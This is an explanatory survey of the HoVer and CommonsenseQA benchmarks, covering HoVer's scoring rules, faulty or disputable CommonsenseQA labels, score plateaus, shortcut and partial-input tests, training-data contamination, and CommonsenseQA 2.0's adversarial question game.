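Baleen also used stronger language models than the 2020 program, so its results don't all come from searching repeatedly. Khattab and colleagues give a more useful comparison, between Baleen after one round of searching and after four. The share of two-hop claims for which it picked exactly the same sentences as the annotators rose from 41% to 47%, but for four-hop claims the share rose from 4% to 33%. This is good evidence that many of the longer claims require a program to read one article before it can find the next, at least when it has to find the articles itself.

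### Judging the claim

The number of hops matters much less once a model has the evidence. When Jiang and colleagues gave BERT all the gold evidence, it labelled 81.2% of the development claims correctly (79.8% with two hops, 83.5% with three and 78.6% with four). People who had the gold articles got 90%. Without any evidence BERT scored 63.7%, so part of its success came from the wording of the claims. A four-hop claim is therefore much harder than a two-hop claim mainly because its evidence is harder to find, so giving a model the gold evidence removes most of the difficulty.

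Accuracy fell to 73.7% when the program had to find the evidence itself. A model doesn't always need all the evidence to get the label right, which may be why accuracy didn't fall further even though the search often failed. For example, a claim that says "Danish" instead of "American" may look wrong to a reader who has seen only Dey's article, and a model can also guess.

### The HoVer score

The HoVer score requires the right label and at least one gold sentence from each gold article. It is less strict than exact match, which requires precisely the sentences the annotators marked. People achieved an exact match for only 56% of claims, since they could reasonably choose a different sentence from the same article.

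HoVer's scoring rules, from UNC Chapel Hill and Verisk Analytics, count only the first three articles a program lists for a two-hop claim, the first four for a three-hop claim and the first five for a four-hop claim, with two sentences from each. A program therefore can't raise its score by submitting hundreds of sentences. It isn't given the number of hops, so it has to rank its evidence carefully.

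Jiang and colleagues tried two versions of the final stage.

| System | Labels correct | HoVer score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on gold evidence | 67.6% | 14.9% |
| BERT trained on evidence the program had found | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| People | 88.0% | 81.0% |

The version that labelled more claims correctly had the slightly lower HoVer score. It was trained on the same sort of incomplete evidence as in the test, which probably made it better at judging from part of the evidence, or at guessing. For about four in five of the claims it labelled correctly, it had not found a gold sentence in every article.

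The human figures come from 100 claims, so people's true HoVer score could be about eight points higher or lower. Participants had unlimited time and could use Wikipedia's own search.

Even this measure can deny credit to a sound answer, because it accepts only one set of articles per claim. Flaherty also umpired the 1970 World Series, whose MVP, Brooks Robinson, is in the Baseball Hall of Fame too. A program that used Robinson to prove the Flaherty claim would give the right label for a good reason but get no credit, because the gold evidence uses Koufax.

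The official leaderboard has only two entries. The 2020 program scored 15.3% on the test set, and Baleen scored 57.5% in 2021. Some recent work has used HoVer without testing the whole task. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) describes a system that looks up its own evidence, but reports macro-F1 for the labels. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) tests the search on 1,000 three-hop and four-hop claims, but its system searches only a small collection of those claims' supporting passages and distractors.

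## How many CommonsenseQA answers are wrong or disputable?

CommonsenseQA includes a question if one of two checkers picked the gold label, while HoVer includes a claim only if at least three of five workers agreed on its label. Most of the labels that passed are reasonable. But when researchers put a sample of CommonsenseQA questions to new people, another option beat the gold label on between 7% and 22% of the questions, depending on how the researchers asked. Models now score around 90%, so faults on this scale affect how to interpret their remaining errors.

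### What the check let through

Suppose that a share p of people would pick a question's gold label. Two checkers working separately both miss it with probability (1 − p)², so the question survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)²

| Share of people who pick the gold label | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.75% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 20% (the rate for blind guessing) | 36% |

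A question had a 75% chance of entering CommonsenseQA even if half of people would choose an answer other than its gold label. If people chose the gold label only as often as random guessing would, the chance was still more than one in three.

The number of poor questions that remain depends on how many the writers produced, which nobody knows. In an invented example, every question is either good, and 97% of people pick the gold label, or poor, and 20% do. For the check to remove 15% of all questions, as it did, about 23% of the questions written would have to be poor. About 10% of the remaining questions would then be poor, and people would score about 89% on the finished dataset, as crowd workers did. Other mixtures would match both figures, so the 10% is only an illustration, but a fair number of bad labels would be consistent with everything the CommonsenseQA paper reports.

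### Rating each option on its own

The most direct evidence comes from having people judge the answers again. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues reasoned that the correct answer to a commonsense question should be the most plausible one, so people should be able to identify it by rating the plausibility of each option without seeing the others.

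The researchers took 125 questions from the development split and paired each question with each of its five options. Five people rated each pair on a scale from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), giving 3,125 ratings. Nobody rated more than one option for the same question, so raters couldn't compare the options. The raters all lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had at least an undergraduate degree.

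Gold labels had an average rating of 4.23, compared with 3.23 for the second-best option for each question. But for 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%), another option had a higher average rating than the gold label. Palta and colleagues call these questions "plausibly problematic". Because the sample is small, the share of such questions in the whole dataset could be from about 15% to 30%.

In many of these cases, the gold label was rated only slightly below the top option. Across all 125 questions, the top-rated option averaged 4.33, only 0.10 above the gold label. That gap comes entirely from the 28 problematic questions, where the difference averaged a little under half a point, or about two points in total across the five raters for each option. Different raters could easily have reversed some of the results.

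The researchers therefore read all 28 questions to see what was wrong with them.

| Fault | What the question asks | The trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | what you might do plenty of when watching a film with friends | "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" all fit |
| Options don't match the question | which regions of a town would have had a dime store | "old movie" and "past" are not regions of a town |
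| Incoherent | what a flower's neighbor did when the flower grew tall to compete for sunlight | the question doesn't explain who the neighbor is |
| No good answer | what a person would need to do if their captain died at sea | the options are "cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew" |

Ambiguity and mismatched options were the most common faults, and some questions had more than one fault. Nearly all of the 28 problematic questions had an obvious fault, while most of the 28 unproblematic questions that the researchers read for comparison had none. The researchers don't mention hiding which group a question came from, so their expectations may have made the difference look larger.

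A flawed question can still have the right label. Most people would guess that the flower's neighbor is another plant, and a test-taker would probably choose "man crew" because the other four options are clearly worse. The ambiguous film question is more damaging because a sensible person could pick any of three answers and be marked wrong by chance.

### Choosing among the options

One objection to rating options in isolation is that people who take the test see all five together, and can use them to work out what the question writer had in mind. Someone rating "get information" as a reason to read gossip magazines might reasonably give it a 5, and someone else might give "entertained" a 5 as well, but a person who sees both has to decide which is more typical.

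Palta and colleagues also showed people the full questions. They collected five votes on each, and five more if the leading option was less than two votes ahead. The majority vote matched the gold label in over 87% of cases, so it differed from roughly one label in eight. People also agreed with each other more when choosing than when rating, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 compared with 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

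The objection is partly right. The top-rated option matched the one people chose in only 77.2% of questions, so the two methods give different answers about as often as the ratings differ from the gold labels (22.4%). Some of that 22.4% comes from the rating method and would disappear in an ordinary test.

The strongest candidates for wrong labels are the questions for which people preferred another option to the gold label both when rating the options and when choosing an answer. The published percentages allow a rough count for 115 of the questions. The researchers used the other ten as worked examples for the language models they tested. People's votes matched the gold label for 70.4% of the problematic questions, or 19 of 27, which leaves about eight strong candidates, or 7% of the 115.

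GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, correctly answered 81 of the 88 unproblematic questions (92.0%) and 16 of the 27 problematic ones (59.3%). The second figure is rough because it is based on only 27 questions. GPT-4 agreed with the people's vote on 74.1% of the problematic questions, more often than it agreed with the gold label, so several of its answers were marked wrong even though most people gave the same ones.

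Palta and colleagues also conclude that problematic questions hurt models more than people. On CommonsenseQA, this is true of GPT-4 but not of the average of the nine models they tested. That average fell by 19 points on the problematic questions, while the score of the people's vote fell by 22. Models and people seem to be guessing to about the same extent when a question has no clear answer.

### Faults found in passing

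*VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024) made a new version of CommonsenseQA by generating new answer options for the development questions. While checking these options, experts also noted problems with 29 of the original questions.

These 29 questions are 2.4% of the 1,221 development questions, and the true share is almost certainly higher because the experts were not auditing the labels. Only one of the 29 comes from the last 380 or so questions. Faults are unlikely to be so much rarer at the end of a shuffled list, so the experts probably looked less closely there.

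Some of these labels are plainly wrong. One question asks what you need to wear when hiking, and the gold label is "shin splints", a pain in the lower leg. In another, someone measures a high electrical current and suspects that the wires have too much of something. The gold label is "resistance", which would lower the current. In three questions the gold label appears twice among the options, so a model can pick the right word and still be marked wrong. The answer to a question about the location of the newest baseball stadium will go out of date, if it hasn't already.

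Other complaints are less serious. One question misspells "briefcase", but this doesn't change the answer, since a briefcase going through an x-ray machine is still most likely at an airport. The list also includes a question about Kramer, who wrote a self-referential book, and Qian and colleagues see no clear connection between the question and its gold label, "coffee table". Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, recognised it as a reference to *Seinfeld*, an American sitcom in which a character called Kramer writes a coffee-table book about coffee tables. The label is therefore right, but everyday experience won't help people find it if they haven't heard of the programme.

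### Flags from a language model

Song and Park wanted a cheap way to find questions that a person should review, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort questions into three groups: acceptable, unclear question, and unclear options. It flagged 184 of 1,000 CommonsenseQA questions (18.4%), split almost evenly between the two faults. It flagged 2.8% of questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and 0.8% from ARC, a test of school science.

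The 18.4% is close to the 22.4% from the plausibility ratings, but they measure different things. The flags cover only clarity. Song and Park deliberately left out whether the gold label was wrong or several answers were right, because models often flag those problems where there are none. Typical causes of a flag were pronouns that could refer to anything, unfinished sentences, and stray distractors such as "wisconsin" and "hatred". A stray distractor makes a question easier, and the gold label may still be correct.

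The flags are also unreliable. In 77 cases, GPT-4o-mini flagged a question after reasoning that it was fine, and Song and Park had to correct these. They could compare their flags with expert judgements only on MMLU, where experts had found flaws in 9 of 373 questions. The classifier and a second test together flagged 11 questions, including four of those nine, so seven flags were false alarms and five flawed questions were missed. Nobody has made the same comparison for CommonsenseQA, whose many informal questions could produce a different rate of false alarms.

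The second test offers a better clue to what is wrong with the bad labels. Song and Park replaced all the distractors with names of unrelated cities, such as Paris and Seoul, so that a sound gold label should be easy to spot. They used a four-option version of CommonsenseQA and three small models. With the question hidden, the models scored 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the question shown, they averaged 83.4% with the normal distractors and 99.1% with the cities. One of the few failures was a question about where people went to try blowfish. The gold label was "fish market", but one of the random cities was Tokyo, which is famous for blowfish.

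The gold label is the only option that isn't a city, so a model might choose it just because it stands out. With that caveat, the result suggests that gold labels are rarely absurd on their own. The models mostly go wrong when another option is also attractive, which fits what Palta and colleagues found by reading the questions.

### Does common sense have one right answer?

Better editing could fix the shin splints item and the duplicated options, but not a question on which sensible people disagree. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) argues that such disagreement is so common that a single correct label often doesn't exist.

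The study used 4,407 short statements, of which 581 came from ConceptNet and others from news stories, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms and members of the public. Each of 2,046 people in the United States rated 50 statements, answering whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

From the answers, the researchers calculated how far each statement counts as common sense:

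- consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|, which is 0 if people split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous
- awareness = the share who correctly predict what the majority thinks
- commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 of them expected most others to agree. This gives the statement a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95, and an overall score of 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up, so its consensus is about 0.14.

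When Nguyen and colleagues split the raters randomly into two halves and scored the statements separately in each, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. They take this as a sign of how much people's common sense varies. But part of the disagreement must be chance, since only about 11 or 12 people in each half rated a given statement. The usual statistical correction for halving a sample raises the correlation to about 0.75.

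The disagreement is probably also milder in CommonsenseQA than in this collection, which has more than 700 aphorisms. On a 100-point scale, statements of fact scored 9.4 points higher than opinions. Statements about the physical world also scored higher than those about social life, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. The largest topic in CommonsenseQA is where things are usually found, and people mostly agree about that. A single gold label such as "hen house" is much easier to defend than one for a question about whether constant travel is exhilarating or exhausting.

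The survey's second question is closer to what CommonsenseQA demands. To get credit for the travel question, a person who finds travel exhausting has to set that aside and predict what someone else would call the typical answer. A high score therefore partly measures skill at predicting the views of the American crowd workers who wrote and checked the questions. That skill is useful and arguably part of common sense, but it may not extend to predicting the views of people elsewhere. Palta and colleagues' ratings can't show whether it does, because their raters were all in the United States too.

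Nguyen and colleagues scored 35 language models in the same way as individual people. Twenty-five of them scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 8.6 percentage points in the score. But some small open models, such as Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XXL, matched or beat much larger commercial ones. Most of these models would do well on CommonsenseQA, so a model can evidently agree with its gold labels without sharing most people's opinions across a wider range of statements.

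Wrong or disputable labels are also common in other tests of this kind. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer items from nine tests, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. Participants' answers matched the recorded labels only 69.7% of the time on average. Those topics are more subjective than most of CommonsenseQA, and participants rated each option on a slider, which probably increased the disagreement, as it did for Palta and colleagues.

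HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best continuation of a short text, is a closer comparison. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. The reviewing model classified 1.1% as having the wrong answer marked as best and 8.0% as having several correct options. CommonsenseQA probably also has a small number of wrong labels and a larger number that are one of two or three defensible answers.

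### Scores from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the larger BERT scored 55.9% on the five-option test, while crowd workers scored 88.9%. RoBERTa closed much of the gap within months. In *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) reported that their system, KEAR, had reached human parity with a score of 89.4%. KEAR gives a language model information from outside sources as it answers.

The claim was correct in that KEAR's score of 89.4 is higher than the human score of 88.9, but half a point is about six questions on a set the size of the official test. The human score is also a rough average for unscreened crowd workers. KEAR had matched a typical crowd worker, on a test whose labels were unreliable at about that level of accuracy.

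Scores have barely risen since. *General Decision Models*, a paper from October 2026, tests a range of systems on 200 CommonsenseQA questions. It reports 91.0% for its own model, SII-Decision-27B, and 89.0% for another system, Jev. Two much smaller models, with 0.8 billion parameters each, scored 54.5% and 56.5%, about the same as BERT in 2019.

| Year | System | Questions | Accuracy | Reported by |
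|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT (larger version) | official test | 55.9% | Talmor and colleagues |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | development split | 77.5% | *KagNet* |
| 2021 | KEAR | CommonsenseQA benchmark | 89.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 115 from the development split | 84.3% | Palta and colleagues |
| 2024 | OpenChat 3.5 | development split | 87.8% | Qian and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen-2.5 7B | sample of 1,000 | 83.4% | Song and Park |
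| 2026 | SII-Decision-27B | sample of 200 | 91.0% | *General Decision Models* |

The rows differ in their questions and methods, so small gaps between them mean little. With 200 questions, a score of 91% could easily be four points too high or too low. In the same 2026 comparison, the 4-billion-parameter version of a model called kev scored 83.5% and the 9-billion-parameter version scored 80.5%, a difference of six questions that is probably due to chance.

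The best score in the table rose by more than 33 points between 2019 and 2021, but by less than two points in the next five years. Language models improved greatly over those five years, so a lack of common sense is an unlikely reason for the plateau. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, also scores above GPT-4 in the table, although GPT-4 was much more capable in general. By 2024, the test had stopped separating strong models from weaker ones, at least in the upper part of its range.

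### What a score near 90% means

A model's accuracy combines its results on questions with a clear answer and its results on disputed ones:

accuracy = (share of clear questions × accuracy on them) + (share of disputed questions × accuracy on them)

In Palta and colleagues' sample of 115 questions, 76.5% were clear and 23.5% were problematic. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the clear questions and 59.3% on the problematic ones, or 84.3% overall. A model that made no mistakes on the clear questions would score about 93% if it matched the gold label on the problematic ones as often as the human majority vote did. It would score about 88% if it matched only half of them, as it might when choosing between two good answers. A model that always gave the human majority's answer would score about 87%.

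A fair estimate of the practical ceiling is therefore around 90%, though the sample is small and the true figure could be several points higher or lower. If that is right, a model that scores 90% may have nothing left to learn about everyday life from CommonsenseQA.

A model can score above the ceiling, but the extra points increasingly come from knowing the dataset. Fine-tuning can teach it what the question writers tend to have in mind, and contamination can expose it to the gold labels. A perfect score would require answering that hikers need to wear shin splints, which are an injury.

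The ceiling also limits comparisons between models. The difference between 60% and 85% is far too large for label noise to explain, so CommonsenseQA can still show large differences in knowledge between small models. But a difference between 89% and 91% could come entirely from disputed questions. On ComVE, a different dataset in which people label short sentences as plausible or implausible, noise in the labels can change ChatGPT's score by more than 4 points.

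When a model scores near the ceiling, it is more useful to know which questions it gets wrong than how many. GPT-4 made 18 errors in Palta and colleagues' sample, and 11 of them were on the 27 problematic questions. Its overall score of 84.3% was below the human level of 88.9%, but on the 88 clear questions, which have a good answer, it scored 92.0%, almost the same as the 92.6% for a group of people voting together.

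## Can a model answer CommonsenseQA without common sense?

A model can get even a clear question right through a shortcut. In some tests of common sense, a model can often pick the right option without seeing the question. That shortcut works poorly on CommonsenseQA. There are stronger doubts about the test when a model can match words in the question to words in the options, or has trained on other questions by the same writers.

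### How much depends on the distractors

Talmor and colleagues also tested their 2018 models on an easier version of CommonsenseQA. They kept each question and the answer marked correct, but replaced the four distractors with random concepts from ConceptNet.

| Program | Real distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (larger version), fine-tuned | 55.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT, fine-tuned | 45.5% | 87.2% |
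| Averaged word vectors, trained on the questions | 31.5% | 74.8% |
| Similarity of ConceptNet word vectors, no training | 29.1% | 54.0% |

Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The third program averages the vectors of all the words in a question, so it loses their order and can't follow a condition such as staying dry. It still got three questions in four right with random distractors, so knowing roughly which words go together is enough for most questions when the wrong options come from unrelated topics. With the real distractors it scored 31.5%, so this kind of association gets a model only a little above chance on the actual test.

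BERT's 92.3% with random distractors also helps to explain its errors. It could nearly always tell which option belonged to the question's topic, and it went wrong when several did. Song and Park's city names had a similar effect on newer models, as the last section described. Rewriting the options can therefore change the difficulty a great deal. Random distractors raised BERT's score by 36 points, which is about the gap between its real score and the best scores of 2026.

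### Clues in the wording

To find out where BERT went wrong, Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 development questions into types, sometimes putting a question under more than one.

| Type of question | Share of sample | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A surface clue points to the answer | 35% | 77.7% |
| Negation or opposites | 7% | 42.8% |
| Factual knowledge | 13% | 38.4% |
| A distractor is a vaguer version of the answer | 31% | 35.4% |
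| The answer must meet two conditions | 23% | 23.8% |

One question asks what someone has "a good sense of" if they laugh after a surprise. A model trained on text that often includes the phrase "a good sense of humor" can complete it without using any knowledge of surprises. Looking for an answer that repeats a word from the question would not be enough, because "laughter" is one of the distractors. Another question asks what you can use to store a book while traveling, so the answer must meet two conditions. The gold label is "suitcase", and the distractor "library of congress" fits storing books but not traveling.

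BERT did hardly better than guessing on the 23 questions with two conditions. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 11% to 44%, but even the top of that range is well below its score on questions with surface clues. BERT got about 27 of its right answers, roughly half the total, on the questions with surface clues.

Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, used two measures to examine what BERT relied on and found that it used relevant commonsense knowledge. A strong clue also makes a question easier for a model that has the relevant knowledge, so doing better on such questions doesn't show that BERT was only completing phrases.

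Current models can't be failing the way BERT did. If 23% of questions have two conditions and a model gets only 24% of those right, it can't score above about 82% overall, even if it answers everything else perfectly. A model that scores 90% must be getting most of the two-condition questions right, though the score doesn't show how.

### Answering from the options alone

In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained and tested two models on CommonsenseQA's answer options without the questions. RoBERTa scored 21.8%, and COMET(BART), a model with extra training on a graph of everyday knowledge, scored 18.4%. Random guessing would score 20% on average, and on a set of this size both results are close enough to that to be luck. This is a demanding check because the models had thousands of training examples from which to learn any pattern in the options.

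Song and Park's models, which had no special training for the test, also did little better than chance when the question was hidden. Song and Park ran the same experiment on other tests, so the results can be compared.

| Test | Chance level | Options only | With the question | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, five options | 20% | 21.8% | 73.8% | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
| CommonsenseQA, cut to four | 25% | 26.7% | 83.4% | three small models, prompted |
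| MMLU | 25% | 32.5% | 60.2% | three small models, prompted |
| ARC | 25% | 40.5% | 91.4% | three small models, prompted |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 58.0% | 73.3% | three small models, prompted |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.5% | 79.5% | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |

PIQA asks for the better of two ways to do a practical task, such as filtering water on a camping trip. RoBERTa scored only six points lower when it was given the two options without the task.

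CommonsenseQA probably owes its good result to how its makers grouped the concepts. "Waterfall" is the correct answer to one river question and a distractor in the other two, and the same is true of "bridge" and "valley". A program given only those words has no basis for choosing among them. The two distractors that workers added later aren't balanced in this way. A program that learned to recognize both and guessed among the other three options would score 33%, so RoBERTa's 21.8% suggests it learned very little about them.

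Song and Park's method of cutting the items to four options introduced a flaw. They removed option E unless it was the right answer, in which case they removed D and relabeled E as D. If the right answers were originally spread evenly over the five letters, D would then be right about 40% of the time, so a program that always answered D would score well above the 26.7% that the models scored with the question hidden. The models had no training on these items and evidently didn't use this pattern, but a fine-tuned model probably would.

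Larger models might also get more out of the options. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues tested models of six sizes on the answers alone in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021). On HellaSwag, the smallest scored 25.8% and the largest, Gopher, scored 57.0%. On Social IQa, a test about social situations, size made almost no difference, and Gopher stayed within three points of chance. Stronger models seem to benefit only if the options contain clues to the answer. The small models in Song and Park's main experiment all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their result is weaker evidence about the leading models of 2026.

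A strong model could also succeed by inferring the missing question from the answer options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes an experiment in which LLaMA saw only the options of ARC questions, guessed each question and then answered its guess. In 43 cases, it picked the correct answer and its guessed question had an answer among the options. In 42% of those cases, the guessed question meant the same as the real one.

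*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, counts an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the right answer from the options alone and fail to reconstruct the question. In its example, the options include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. It might also infer that the question is about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the world.

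This strategy would be harder in CommonsenseQA. Someone who saw "hen house" and "English hunt" among the options of the fox question could guess that it was about foxes, but would not know whether it asked where foxes live or where people would not want them.

### What a partial-input test proves

These experiments are partial-input tests, and a poor score on one is easy to over-interpret. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this with an artificial example in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They used SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and added a code word to each sentence. When the first sentence contained the word A, the word B in the second meant "follows", F meant "contradicts" and D meant "neither".

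Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a model given only one sentence can't use its code word to predict the label. The dataset therefore passes a partial-input test, even though a model given both sentences can predict every label from the two code words alone.

Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised its score to 74.6%. In one case, the extra word was "camera" and the second sentence described a boy crying. The model correctly chose "contradicts", apparently because children in the training examples smile at cameras.

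The most likely shortcuts in CommonsenseQA pair words in the question with a word in an option, as "a good sense of" goes with "humor". A model shown only the options can't use these pairs, so the low scores from options alone don't rule them out. It is also hard to separate these shortcuts from knowledge. People do smile at cameras, for example, and a test of everyday associations should give some credit for knowing that. An association is a problem when it is enough to answer a question that was meant to require more.

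A high score from a model given only part of the input can also be misread. It proves that a cue exists, but a model given the whole item may not use that cue. Xu and Gao (2026) demonstrated this difference in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, using logs of AI agents in which a judge model has to find the step where something went wrong. In one set of logs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the faulty step, so the rule "pick the last step with reasoning" was 99.7% accurate.

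Xu and Gao then added more reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. The judges they had fine-tuned on the logs lost between 31 and 99 points, while those they had only prompted lost at most 9. Both groups could use the cue, but only the fine-tuned judges relied on it heavily. For the same reason, high CommonsenseQA scores deserve more suspicion when they come from fine-tuned models, as most of the early results do.

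Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, checked whether cues in the options affect how models rank. They pooled 7,611 questions from CommonsenseQA and five other tests, and found that the 12 language models they tried often did better than chance when shown only the options. They then searched the pool for pairs of questions where the correct answer to each was a wrong option for the other. Both questions in a pair got the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but had different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can get only half of these right.

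The models ranked in nearly the same order on the 820 paired questions as on the full pool. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on how many worked examples the models received. No model ranked where it did mainly because it guessed from the options. The result supports the rankings more than the scores, because the order would also stay the same if all the models relied on the cues equally.

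### Changing the words, or the test

Other experiments give the model the whole question, so they can reveal shortcuts that a partial-input test misses. Branco and colleagues used a program that replaces words with close synonyms until the model changes its answer. These changes should not matter, but they reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 73.8% to 53.6%. The drop on PIQA was even larger, from 79.5% to 30.6%.

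The 20-point drop probably overstates the problem. The program searches for the substitutions that cause the largest drop, so ordinary rewording would cause a smaller one. Some of the synonyms may also change the right answer, a particular risk in CommonsenseQA because its options average only 1.5 words.

After training on CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa scored 68.7% on PIQA, where chance is 50%, and 38.4% on the harder ARC questions, where chance is 25%. Training on ARC itself raised the ARC score to only 43.5%. A model that had learned only the peculiarities of CommonsenseQA would not have done so well on science questions, so at least part of what RoBERTa learned from the dataset was useful elsewhere.

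### Ruling out an option with ConceptNet

A model with access to ConceptNet may be able to rule out the distractor that a worker wrote, which is why Tel-Aviv University flags such models on its leaderboard. A good model probably gains less from this than a model that guesses, because it would already reject many of the worker-written distractors.

Song and Park ran three models on the same questions with five options and with four. Having one fewer option raised accuracy by 1.6 points for Llama-3, 3.1 for Qwen-2.5 and 4.2 for Gemma-2. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gain, because Song and Park removed options by position, regardless of who wrote them.

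The programs of 2018 don't seem to have exploited the leak. Talmor and colleagues trained three of them with word vectors built from ConceptNet and again with ordinary ones, and all three scored about 3 to 5 points lower with the ConceptNet vectors. But word vectors represent ConceptNet's graph only roughly, and a system that looks up the relations directly is more likely to spot the odd one out. The leak could account for all of a two- or three-point gain that such a system gets from ConceptNet.

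### Learning the habits of a few writers

The same few people wrote most of the training and test questions, so a fine-tuned model can learn how they phrase things and what they regard as the obvious answer.

Geva and colleagues recommended using different writers for training and testing. When they tried this with groups of five writers who had each written fewer questions, BERT's results ranged from 9.5 points lower than on a random split to 6.5 points higher. Repeated runs for the same group varied by about as much, so the groups were too small to show how well BERT performs on questions from new writers.

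Branco and colleagues' transfer experiment gives a rough upper limit on how much RoBERTa gained from learning the question writers' habits. RoBERTa scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA after training only on PIQA, and 73.8% after training on CommonsenseQA. The difference of nearly 19 points also includes gains from new knowledge and practice at choosing among five options, so the habits alone probably account for much less.

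A prompted model gets no such advantage, provided that it didn't meet the questions earlier in its training.

### Copies in the training data

Estimates of how much of CommonsenseQA appears in training data vary widely. Branco and colleagues searched five large text collections for eight-word sequences from the development questions and found matches for 5.08% of the questions, or about 62. RoBERTa did not benefit from the matches, scoring 72.6% on the matching questions and 73.9% on the rest.

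*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, puts the contaminated share at 30%. Meta chose a separate contamination threshold for each test, based on which one showed the largest significant benefit from contamination, so its 30% and Branco's 5% measure different things. Meta estimated the benefit by comparing accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on its clean part. The estimated gains for the three sizes of Llama 3 were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6 points. A gain of 0.8 points would mean that the model's accuracy was about 2.7 points higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones.

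*FLUX* (2026) describes a search of about 62 million documents for copies of nine tests, including CommonsenseQA. Only 243 documents matched, 190 of them for MMLU and HellaSwag. Even a few matches can matter, because a single file can contain the whole development split with its answers.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared more than 20 models and found that most scored highest on items whose question and answer had both appeared online. The largest LLaMA-2 model gained 6% on contaminated HellaSwag items and 11% on contaminated ARC items, and larger models generally seemed to benefit more from such copies. An eight-word match with an unrelated sentence in a novel helps a model much less, which may be why Branco and colleagues saw no gain.

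All these searches detect only near-exact copies, so they miss paraphrases and translations. The searches for CommonsenseQA also cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then train chat models to follow instructions, and in that training they can include older datasets rewritten as requests and replies. CommonsenseQA is easy to include because its training answers are public and collections such as UnifiedQA already package it with other question-answering datasets.

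Using the training split in this way breaks no rule, but it means the model has had a form of fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, even if the experimenter only writes a prompt. The model may have picked up the question writers' habits. The measured effects of copied text are small, under one point in Llama 3's case. Nobody has a comparable figure for instruction training in the leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish the data.

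### A game to beat the model

Alon Talmor and Jonathan Berant, two of CommonsenseQA's creators, built *CommonsenseQA 2.0* with five colleagues in response to the general problem of shortcuts. The people who wrote the original questions never saw how a model answered them. For the new set, people played a game called Teach-Your-AI and earned points by writing yes/no questions that a model got wrong, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Exposing the limits of AI through Gamification*.

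The game suggested a topic and a phrase, such as "playing card" and "is capable of", and one player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". The model, a version of RoBERTa, then answered yes or no. The player earned 5 points if the model was wrong, plus 4 for each suggestion used, and 3 points if the model was right. Other players checked the questions, and the writer lost points if the checkers disagreed with the answer or the question made no sense.

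The researchers retrained the model on the new questions five times to keep players from repeatedly exploiting the same weakness. This also made later questions harder for other, much larger models, whose accuracy on new questions fell from 74% to 66%. Players wrote 144,682 questions, and the researchers kept 14,343, at about half the original's cost per question.

| Answered by | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
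|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 52.9% | 0.06 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 67.8% | 0.36 |
| UNICORN-11B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.40 |
| People, by majority vote | 94.1% | 0.88 |

UNICORN, a version of T5 with extra training on commonsense tests, had set records on several of them, including the original CommonsenseQA. The gap between models and people returned on CommonsenseQA 2.0, whose questions were collected through a game. After correction for guessing, UNICORN scored 0.40 on it, close to the 0.45 that BERT scored on the original in 2019.

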